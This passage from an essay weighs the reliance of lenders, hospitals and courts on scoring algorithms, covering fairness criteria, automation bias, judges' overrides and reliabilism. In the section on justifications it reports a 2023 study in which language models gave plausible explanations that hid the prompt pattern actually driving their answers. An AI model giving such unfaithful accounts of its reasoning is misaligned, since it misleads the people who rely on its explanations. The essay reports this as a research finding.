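| Positive predictive value | 70% | 50% |

A high score now means a 70% risk in group A but only 50% in group B. A judge who treats all high scores alike will be too harsh on group B relative to group A.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a more general result in 2016, for scores with any number of levels. Their three conditions are that scores are calibrated in each group, that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the program predicts perfectly. Scores can come close to meeting all three only if one of these is nearly true.

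The case for calibration is that a judge can use the same risk threshold for everyone. If the harm of wrongly detaining someone doesn't depend on their group, and neither does the harm of wrongly releasing them, a threshold based on those harms is the same for both groups. Equalizing error rates would generally require different thresholds, so the court would detain some people and release others with the same risk. The case for equal error rates is that innocent people shouldn't bear more of the burden of mistakes because others in their group offend more often.

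Calibration is also less reassuring when the records count arrests rather than crimes. Suppose half the people in each group commit another crime, but police catch 80% of the offenders in the first group and 40% in the second. The arrest rates are then 40% and 20%. A score calibrated to arrests will show the first group as twice as risky, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

A code review could confirm that a program meets a specification requiring calibrated scores, or one requiring equal error rates, but it can't determine which standard a court should use. Somebody has to make that choice when writing the specification.

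## Does a human check prevent misplaced reliance?

Organisations that use scoring systems often answer critics by saying that a person makes the final decision. A loan officer can overrule a credit score, a radiologist reads the scan herself, and detectives are supposed to look for other evidence before they act on a face match. This answer holds only if these people notice when the system is wrong and accept its result when it is right.

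### Why polish persuades

Technical material tends to impress people who can't evaluate it. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees to read two real abstracts and rate the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers. To one of them, chosen at random, Eriksson added a sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation made no sense there, but on average it raised the rating:

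| Reader's degree | Readers | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |
| All | 200 | 4.7 points |

The average gain is small compared with the differences between individual readers, and 16 medical graduates are too few to draw firm conclusions about doctors. Eriksson suspects that people gave the equation credit because they couldn't judge it, but he didn't test this. The effect was no weaker in people who had read over 100 research reports than in those who had read 10 to 100. A bank manager who can't follow a supplier's mathematics may be in much the same position as the humanities graduates.

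People can also stay confident in an algorithm despite evidence of its mistakes. *Influence of the algorithm's reliability and transparency in the user's decision-making process* (Zanwar, 2023) describes an experiment in which 61 people, most of them medical students or professionals, estimated the chance that each of 15 skin lesions was a melanoma. An algorithm also gave estimates. For half the participants it was right every time, and for the others it was noticeably wrong about three lesions. People who used the unreliable version rated their confidence in it at 3.4 out of 5, which wasn't significantly lower than the rating for the reliable one.

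But they didn't copy it blindly. Their estimates differed from the unreliable algorithm's by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for the reliable one. With only about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of confidence. Still, it does suggest that asking staff how much they trust a program won't show a hospital whether they would catch its mistakes.

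### Aversion and appreciation

Other experiments have found too little trust. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that watching an algorithm make forecasts made people less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even if they had seen it do better than the human. They called this algorithm aversion. Some companies seem to expect it from their customers. Stitch Fix, which uses algorithms to help choose clothes, puts a personal note from a stylist in every parcel.

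That example comes from Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, who found the opposite reaction. They measured how far people move towards advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 20%, a program estimates 60% and she settles on 30%, she has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points toward the program's estimate, giving its advice a weight of 0.25. Study participants gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people.

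The two results are compatible because the conditions differed. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg's generally had no feedback on how good the advice was. The preference for algorithms also shrank when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters in national security gave the advice less weight than lay people did, which made the forecasters' estimates less accurate.

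Staff may trust a new system too much until they see it fail, and then trust it too little. Loan officers' experience is also one-sided, because they never learn which refused applicants would have repaid.

### When a second opinion makes things worse

Whether a human check helps depends on three numbers. Let e be the share of cases the system gets wrong, c the share of those mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of the system's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then

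final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

and the check reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × w.

For example, a system might be wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who corrects 40% of its mistakes and overturns 5% of its correct outputs fixes 40 cases and spoils 45, so there are 105 errors instead of 100. If a better system is wrong in 20 cases, the same reviewer fixes 8 and spoils 49. The better the system, the more careful the reviewer has to be about disagreeing with it. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad.

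### Radiologists with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It lowers c, the share of mistakes that the reviewer corrects. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists, who sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories that run from clearly normal to probably cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

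| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. But the comparison is between good and bad advice, so part of the gap could be due to good advice helping. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

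*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of radiologists reading mammograms with a real program. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with the program's marks. The program had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers was 71% without the program and 39% with it.

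False alarms did much less harm. In another 14 cases, the program had marked something as suspicious in a woman without cancer. Readers cleared 39% of these cases with the program and 21% without it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers think readers may dismiss false marks. That is plausible, since a reader can examine a mark and reject it, but has nothing to check when the program misses a tumour. But all the readers used the program on their second reading, so some of the changes may come from seeing the cases again.

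The researchers tracked the readers' eyes and found that their gaze settled slightly less often on cases with a missed cancer (0.44 times a second, down from 0.47). The radiologist Filippo Pesapane says in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that this explains the mechanism, but such a small difference seems unlikely to account for a fall of 32 percentage points by itself.

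These results don't contradict the Swedish trial in which radiologists found more cancers with AI support. They come from cases that researchers chose so that the program missed 14 of 40 cancers, and a program may do much better in ordinary screening. Suppose a program flags 85 of 100 cancers. Without it, radiologists find 70 of those 85 and 11 of the other 15. With it, they find 80 of the 85 but only 6 of the other 15. The total rises from 81 to 86, so a hospital would do well to use the program, even though the radiologists now miss 9 of the 15 cancers that the program misses, instead of 4. A trial can therefore show that a program and a radiologist do well together even if the radiologist has become worse at catching the program's mistakes.

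Experience may protect people from AI errors better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the program wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. The study had only nine readers, and the program's errors were all false alarms, which the experienced mammogram readers had also resisted.

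### Losing the skill to check

A person who relies on a program for long enough may become worse at the task without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied this in 2025 at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI points out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that the 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

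The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. Allowing for chance, the fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, HMP Global Learning Network reports, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This comparison was over time, so other things may also have changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. Busier clinics, for example, could have had the same effect. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes contrary evidence from another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, as reassuring. Loss of skill is therefore a real possibility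 but has not been established. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch a program's mistakes can test for this loss by having them do some examinations without the program.

### When judges overrule an algorithm

Bail cases provide unusually good evidence about how people override algorithms in real decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large city on the American east coast where an algorithm recommends whether to release or detain each defendant before trial, and judges can overrule it. By law, the judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new crime, so there is an agreed standard for comparing them with the algorithm.

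The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a strict judge would otherwise look skilful just for releasing few people. For a judge who released 800 of 1,000 defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if she had instead released the 800 whom the algorithm rated safest. Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved, but the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use the records of lenient judges to estimate what similar defendants do when released.

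Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 19 more defendants committing misconduct among 800 released. When they overruled the algorithm, about 90% of the judges did worse than it and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by making their overrides at random. These estimates depend on extrapolating from lenient judges to stricter ones, though several ways of doing so gave similar results.

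The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and money, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The two groups had similar years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

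Evidence from other fields is mostly similar. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which managers who often overruled a hiring test ended up with worse employees. They also cite one in which doctors departed from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat, mostly without measurable justification.

People may also follow advice they doubt. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. She attributes this to the protection a recommendation gives judges, who can point to it if a released defendant offends. Dratsch told RSNA, a North American society of radiologists, that automation bias is reduced when people feel accountable for their decisions. But that must depend on what they are blamed for. If a judge gets into trouble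 only when she departs from a recommendation, accountability gives her a reason to follow it.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stress that staff are free to disagree with the algorithm, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green thinks none of these approaches reliably protects people. An agency can evade a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve every output. Freedom to disagree doesn't help if staff disagree in the wrong cases. The policies that require meaningful input don't define it.

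Counting how often a reviewer disagrees with the system is a poor test of the reviewer, although some guidance treats one who nearly always agrees as a rubber stamp. In the bail study, the best and worst judges disagreed with the algorithm about equally often. Too much agreement can still be a problem. In a study Green cites, London police thought live face recognition matches were correct about three times as often as they were.

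Green also argues that these policies make flawed tools seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, the reoffending score, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score has no use if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the court needed evidence that judges know when to disregard it. Oversight policies also let agencies and suppliers take credit for a system's successes and blame the operator for its failures, as Detroit's police chief did when he attributed a wrongful arrest to sloppy investigation.

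Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and has passed rigorous tests, and that people can oversee it in the way the agency claims. This would require experiments, first with lay volunteers and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

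Green is right that an agency should have to prove its claim that human review makes a tool safe. That claim is about how its staff behave, and the agency can test it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's output and the final decision. Once the correct diagnosis is known, those records show how often the clinician overruled the program when it was wrong, and how often she changed a correct decision to a wrong one after seeing its output.

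But Green's evidence doesn't show that oversight always fails. He mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that a technical fault had produced some wrong scores, and that staff overrode many of them. The staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could judge each case without the score. The bail judges who beat the algorithm seem to have had a similar advantage.

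### What too much distrust costs

Green would leave decisions entirely to people unless evidence shows that an algorithm helps, or unless the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. This is a sensible precaution with an untested tool, but it leads to worse decisions if the tool is better than the people. In the bail study, following the algorithm would have reduced misconduct without detaining more people. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists who read 150 mammograms distinguished cancers from healthy cases better with AI than without it. A radiologist who ignored the program on principle would have lost that benefit, and some of her patients might have been diagnosed later.

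People harmed because nobody relied on a helpful system often don't find out. For example, nobody tells a patient that a program would have found her tumour a year earlier. A wrong arrest or a mistaken refusal is easier to trace to a system. Comparing the system with a perfect decision-maker makes the harm from not using it even easier to overlook. Hospitals and courts should compare the system with the people who would otherwise decide, using the same measure of error for both.

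Distrust among the people a system scores is a separate issue. Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022) argue in *Humble Machines* that the public distrusts AI partly out of a well-founded fear of being wrongly labelled untrustworthy. If a lender sets its threshold by counting only its own losses, showing that its model is more accurate than a loan officer won't answer the complaints of good borrowers it refused.

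### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

Suppliers often add explanations to help people decide when to rely on a program, with mixed results. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When the program also showed a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced its output, they followed the wrong advice in 32 of 180 (18%).

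In other experiments that Green reviews, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, sometimes even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. The volunteers who valued New York flats were also worse at spotting a model's large mistakes when they could see how it worked. A heatmap may help when it draws a radiologist's attention to a spot where she can see that nothing is wrong. Pesapane himself warns that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the program's answer but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

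Showing people the algorithm's uncertainty has a similar limitation. In Zanwar's experiment, people who had learned the algorithm's error rate were about as confident in it as people who hadn't. People can't tell from an overall error rate which cases are wrong, so a separate probability for each case should be more useful. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that showing the model's confidence in each prediction helped people rely on it more when it was likely to be right. But their final decisions were no more accurate, probably because they had little information that the model lacked. The number shown must also be a real probability. Pesapane reminds trainees that a score of 87 doesn't mean an 87% chance of cancer.

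Pesapane also advises radiologists to form their own opinion before looking at the program's, but his team's experiment gives only weak support for this. AuntMinnieEurope reports that radiologists who had already read the scan changed a correct answer to match wrong advice in 61 of 180 readings (34%), close to the 36% for those who saw the advice first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues had better results in 2021 with designs that made people think before accepting advice, for example by asking for their own decision first or making them wait for the program's. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings.

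## Is a good track record enough without understanding or reasons?

People are often bad at checking a program's output case by case, so an organisation might prefer to rely on the program's track record. For some seventy years, doctors prescribed aspirin because it helped patients, though nobody knew how it worked. A bank or hospital could likewise use a program because it has usually been right, even if nobody can follow its code or mathematics.

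### Record, justifications and internal operation

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher Moor (1979) names three kinds of evidence that a computer is competent to make a decision: its record, the justifications it gives, and its internal operation, such as the program it runs. He thought the weight of each depends on how clear the standards for a correct decision are.

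Betting on horses has clear standards, because the horse either wins or doesn't. A bettor's record of picking winners therefore matters far more than how well she explains her picks. Grading essays has fuzzy standards. Nobody can count how many "correct" grades a professor has given, but a colleague can read his reasons for a particular grade.

Moor's example of a program that works under fuzzy standards is MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics in the 1970s. It had more than 200 rules and could show a doctor which ones it had used to reach its advice. In an early evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable, but experts sometimes disagreed about the right treatment, so its record could never be completely clear. A doctor could still check whether MYCIN's reasons made sense for her own patient.

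Moor thought that a good enough record could, in principle, justify judging a computer competent without inspecting how its program works, just as we judge other people competent without looking inside their heads. In practice he thought inspection useful, because a program that is generally right can contain hidden bugs. The Post Office's Horizon system had such bugs, though it handled most transactions correctly.

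Decisions about borrowers, patients and suspects fall at different points on Moor's scale:

| Question | What settles it | Standard | What the record lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this applicant repay? | Repayment | Clear | Refused applicants |
| Does this mammogram show cancer? | Biopsy or a later diagnosis | Mostly clear | Tumours that nobody finds |
| Do these photographs show the same person? | Who the people are | Clear | Wanted people whom the search missed |
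| Which treatment is best for this patient? | Trials, expert opinion and her own wishes | Fuzzy | What other treatments would have done |
| Should the court detain this defendant? | His risk, weighed against his liberty | Fuzzy | What detained defendants would have done |

Even when the standards for a decision are clear, an organisation may lack a track record for the cases it needs to decide. Moor said that justifications can matter when this happens. A lender considering a kind of applicant it has always refused would lack such a record.

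Many decisions also combine a question of fact with a question of judgment. A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant has to consider whether he would come back to court if released, and how much risk justifies detaining him. A good record of predicting missed court dates is evidence only about the first question.

Justifications need checking too. MYCIN's rules produced its advice, so a doctor who read them saw the real basis for it. A language model can write a convincing justification for an answer it reached another way. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A), and gave plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. A loan officer who accepted such an explanation would learn very little about why the model refused the applicant.

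### Which decisions to keep from computers

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should never do the work of judges or psychiatrists, because they would always decide on a basis alien to human concerns. Moor replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from abroad may know little about local customs but still be the best person to treat an infection.

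Moor also rejected three rules that sound reasonable:

- Computers should never make decisions that people want to make. If a computer were much better at a diagnosis, keeping the decision for ourselves would cost lives.
- Computers should never make decisions that people make better. Some work is so dangerous or tedious that sparing people from it is worth a few more mistakes.
- Computers should never make decisions that people can't override. If computers drove more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever people took over, it could be right to stop people taking over.

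The only decisions Moor would always keep from computers are those about our basic goals and values, and the priorities among them. We judge every other decision by these, so if a computer changed them, we would have no further standard for judging whether it had done well.

Johnson (2025) replies in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that values and computers' decisions are too intertwined to keep apart. The lender's threshold supports her. It rose from 10% to 25% once the lender also counted the applicant's loss, and either threshold weighs lenders' interests against borrowers' in every decision the program makes. Moor could answer that a person chose the numbers, but often nobody does, for instance when a developer leaves the threshold at a standard 50%. Moor's rule is therefore hard to follow unless somebody looks for such choices and makes them deliberately.

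Moor was more worried that people would avoid responsibility. Nobody can sue a computer, so he thought its users must keep asking what it is competent to do and how that competence has been demonstrated. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer had only listed the 20% of staff with the least seniority.

### Trusting a process without seeing inside it

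Someone with good eyesight is justified in believing that a bus is coming even if she knows nothing about retinas. Philosophers called reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in 2018, under the name computational reliabilism. Physicists had already set a precedent by continuing to use some simulations based on random numbers, although these were inscrutable in practice (Schliesser 2026, *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*).

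Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the idea to medicine, with the example of a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the program is reliable, which means that it gives trustworthy results most of the time, doctors are justified in believing that a dose is right without knowing how the program arrived at it. Their formal definition says that

P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | earlier results good by luck)

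Suppose 1,000 programs guess at random whether a patient needs treatment. The chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, so about one of the programs will have a perfect record after ten patients. Its chance of being right about the eleventh is still 50%. A program that is right 95% of the time could easily have the same perfect record, and a doctor can't tell the two apart without more cases or other evidence.

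Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence, which they call reliability indicators:

- verification and validation, which here mean comparing a program's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether the results depend on doubtful simplifications in the model
- the history of successes and failures with similar methods
- expert knowledge

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) expands these into three groups: technical performance, links with established science, and scrutiny by other researchers and the public. Code quality belongs mainly to the first group, and can count for or against a program. His example of careless coding is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses because its makers had tested the software poorly and provided no backup to catch its errors. He thinks good technical performance is necessary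 but never sufficient.

In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people, and reported an AUC of 0.95. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that the network's outputs still gave no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, because the researchers had ignored everything known about crime from psychology, sociology and law. The pattern may have had little to do with the shape of anyone's face. In 2017 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov pointed out that in the published examples, the non-criminals seemed to be smiling slightly and the criminals frowning.

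### Objections from the commentators

Many people would prefer to have a second program explain an opaque program's outputs. Durán and Jongsma object that the second program may be just as opaque, and somebody would still have to show that its explanations are correct. This is a good argument against explanations added afterwards, but it doesn't apply to models simple enough for people to read without a second program.

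Several researchers published commentaries on the article. Thomas Grote argued that trustworthy medical systems need to detect cases they can't answer. Andrea Ferrario proposed supporting the case for reliance by publishing the designers' goals for a system and how well it meets them. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma identify two common worries: whether reliabilism is a real alternative to transparency, and whether it is enough for trust. They blame part of the resistance on "a practice too deeply rooted in transparency". There may be little to dispute about the second worry, because their article had already said that a justified belief doesn't by itself justify a doctor in acting on it.

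A doctor also needs a way to know that the program is reliable. Discover's *This expert is looking to solve the technology ethics equation* considers a program that is 86% confident that a patient has COVID-19. If the doctor can't question it, she is trusting the manufacturer's claims about its accuracy. The reliability indicators help only if someone independent has examined them, and Durán admits that he can't say in general how to weigh them when they conflict.

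His main success story is a program from the company BenevolentAI, which researchers used in early 2020 to search for drugs that might help against COVID-19. It picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Other scientists objected that the drug might weaken patients' defences against other viruses. A large British trial later found that 12% of hospital patients who received it died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who didn't. Doctors could then rely on the trial instead of the program, whereas a bank that refuses a loan because of a score never gets such a test of its decision.

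### Reliable for whom, for what and for how long?

Suppose a program gives the right answer for 900 of 1,000 patients. It is right for 846 of the 900 patients under 80 (94%), but for only 54 of the 100 older ones (54%). A doctor with an 85-year-old patient should not rely on the overall figure of 90%. The 54% figure would be a better guide. But if her patient also has kidney disease, the record might include only three similar patients, too few for a reliable estimate.

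Philosophers call this the generality problem. Every case belongs to many groups, and a program may be reliable for some of them and not for others. The record doesn't determine which group matters, so the doctor needs some medical knowledge to decide, for example that kidney disease affects the blood tests the program uses. A record is therefore not quite enough by itself, even when the standards are clear.

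Durán accepts that a program may be reliable only locally. He cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. The doctors could have been the ones who were mistaken, but a hospital there couldn't assume that the program would do as well as IBM claimed it did in America. Some of those claims were exaggerated, according to press reports.

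Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, distinguish a system's reliability in the setting where developers built it from its reliability in a new setting. A new drug comes with information about the dose at which it works and the patients it works for, and Ratti and Zuchowski want developers to provide similar information about software. A hospital would need to know who should use the program, what equipment it needs, where its training data came from and how well it works for different groups of patients.

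They also separate what a system does directly from the purpose it serves. An electric screwdriver's direct job is to turn screws, while its purpose may be to help hang a picture. A program can do its direct job very well without serving its purpose. The pneumonia model correctly predicted that asthmatic patients would rarely die, but they survived only because they got intensive care, so the model couldn't serve its purpose of helping doctors decide whom to send home.

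Ratti and Zuchowski conclude that the solution was to document what the data measured, and that the hospital didn't have to choose a simpler model. But the doctors discovered the asthma problem because another program had produced rules that people could read, and a problem is much easier to document once somebody has noticed it.

An almost perfect record can also be misleading. In 2020 a study reported that machine learning could detect cancer from traces of microbes' DNA with an accuracy of 95% to 100%. Three years later Abraham Gihawi and colleagues showed that many of these "microbial" sequences were human DNA. Some of the microbes the model relied on live in extreme environments and had never been found in people. The journal retracted the study in 2024. A biologist could have suspected a problem just from seeing which microbes the model used, but not from the accuracy figures.

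A program's track record can also become out of date. A program might learn to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as a loss of smell, which then become less common as the virus mutates. A hospital that knows which symptoms the program uses can expect it to become less reliable, but a hospital that has only the track record won't find out until the program starts to miss cases.

### Is any software really inscrutable?

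Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, thinks that calling systems black boxes excuses organisations too easily. Even if nobody can trace how a network produced a particular output, people chose its goals, picked the data and decided it was good enough to use. Outsiders can examine those decisions and test how the system behaves. In his view, an organisation that has no good grounds for thinking its system adequate is guilty of malpractice.

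Kroll argues that opacity usually reflects the power of the people who control a system. His point is most obvious for simple programs. Anyone could read a small decision tree, but *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* notes that suppliers can withhold even that as a trade secret. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* adds that many decision-making systems don't use neural networks.

One of Kroll's examples is a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed applicants. Well-dressed people may tend to have higher incomes, so the model could have an excellent record on past borrowers. But dressing well doesn't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants who find out about the model can dress up to get a loan. A lender that understands what the model uses can reject the model before that happens.

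Kroll and Durán disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Neither thinks that anyone has to follow every step of a computation, and both want evidence about how people designed and tested the system. Kroll is also sceptical about giving individuals a right to an explanation, because explaining one decision can't show whether a system treats groups fairly. That is true, but an applicant may just want to know why the bank turned her down.

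### Giving people reasons

A justified belief about a person doesn't settle how to treat her. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a program that reliably predicts which premature babies will develop sepsis. Doctors who accept the same prediction can still disagree about treatment. Some would think it safer to give a high-risk baby antibiotics at once, and others to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects.

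An adult may also want to dispute a decision about her. Blog of the APA (2023) points out that an applicant can't ask a computer for reasons it wasn't designed to give, and may not know whom to complain to. Suppose a lender's program is right about 95% of applicants, but refuses one woman because the credit bureau has confused her with somebody of the same name. The program's record doesn't help her challenge the refusal, but if the lender tells her it refused her because of three missed payments, she can show that they weren't hers.

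The defendant in *State v. Loomis* argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of COMPAS because its formula was secret. The court replied that he could check the answers about himself that went into the score. Checking them would let him correct a mistake in his record, but not show that the formula gave some fact too much weight.

*Transparency as design publicity* argues that an organisation could justify an inscrutable algorithm without explaining each decision, by publishing the algorithm's goals and showing that it meets them overall. This would give the public a reason to accept the system. The paper draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that the outcomes of just institutions are just if people apply the rules consistently. But good institutions also let people appeal, because officials sometimes apply good rules to the wrong facts, as the lender did with the woman's missed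 payments.

Some decisions seem unjust even when the facts are right and the prediction is accurate. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. If the organisers sue one spectator at random, it is more likely than not that he didn't pay. Civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than false, yet few people think he should lose the case. The evidence would count equally against every spectator, including the 499 who paid.

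Relying on a risk score means judging a person by what similar people did. How much that matters depends on the decision. Refusing a loan doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing, and a lender has to estimate risk somehow. Detaining a defendant because similar people reoffended is harder to justify, since he loses his liberty for something he hasn't done and may never do.

The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* goes further, arguing that a computer's decision is different in kind from a person's, even if it is no worse, because a computer can't understand what it is to suffer and so can't be a moral agent. But a bank's managers can understand suffering, and they chose to use the computer, so an applicant who is wrongly refused credit can still say that the bank wronged her.

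### The case against predicting people's futures

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan criticise systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and base decisions about those people on the predictions. These systems include credit and reoffending scores, but not software that reads mammograms or searches for faces, because that software assesses present facts, such as whether a woman has a tumour.

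Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight systems for closer study. They argue that seven objections apply to all eight and that redesign won't easily remove them. Several are familiar from lending, medicine and policing. The outcome recorded in the data may not be the one that matters, the training data may not resemble the people the system will be used on, social outcomes are hard to predict, and changing the algorithm can't resolve differences in how well it works for different groups.

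Another objection is that a good prediction can lead to a bad decision. A judge might detain defendants because a score correctly identifies them as people who will miss their court dates. But some people miss court because they forget, and Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah reported in 2020 that text-message reminders in New York reduced missed court dates by about a fifth. The judge can't learn from an accurate score that a text message would be enough.

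People may also change their behaviour to get a better score, like an applicant who borrows a suit. Giving them a proper chance to contest decisions removes much of the saving that made the system attractive. If a lender's software refuses 10,000 people and each gets half an hour with someone who can reverse the decision, the lender needs 5,000 hours of staff time.

One reply is that human decisions have the same faults. Loan officers can't know the future either, and most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. A judge's stated reasons may also differ from her real ones, and Durán and Jongsma cite John Zerilli and colleagues, who deny that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions.

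This is a good reply to anyone who wants to go back to unaided judgement, but that isn't the only alternative. A lender could use a short published rule, such as refusing anyone with three missed payments in the past year. Its predictions might be somewhat worse, but an applicant could check whether the lender had applied it correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest partial lotteries for some scarce opportunities. Wang and colleagues think developers should have to show that a predictive system isn't harmful, which is reasonable as long as the alternatives are held to the same standard.

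Different people also make different mistakes. An applicant whom one loan officer wrongly refuses can try another bank. If all the banks buy the same model, she will probably get the same wrong answer everywhere, and contesting it may be her only way to get a loan.

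## What do current rules require, good software or good decisions?

An applicant who wants to contest a refusal depends on what the lender legally owes her. Some other rules govern how suppliers write software, and others require evidence of how well its outputs perform. A system can satisfy the rules on code and explanations and still make bad decisions.

### How the developer worked

IEC 62304, an international standard published in 2006 and amended in 2015, sets out how to develop medical software. Developers must plan the work, write down the requirements, test the code, control changes and deal with reported faults. The amount of documentation depends on how much harm a fault could do. For software that could contribute to a death or serious injury, developers must write a detailed design for every unit of code.

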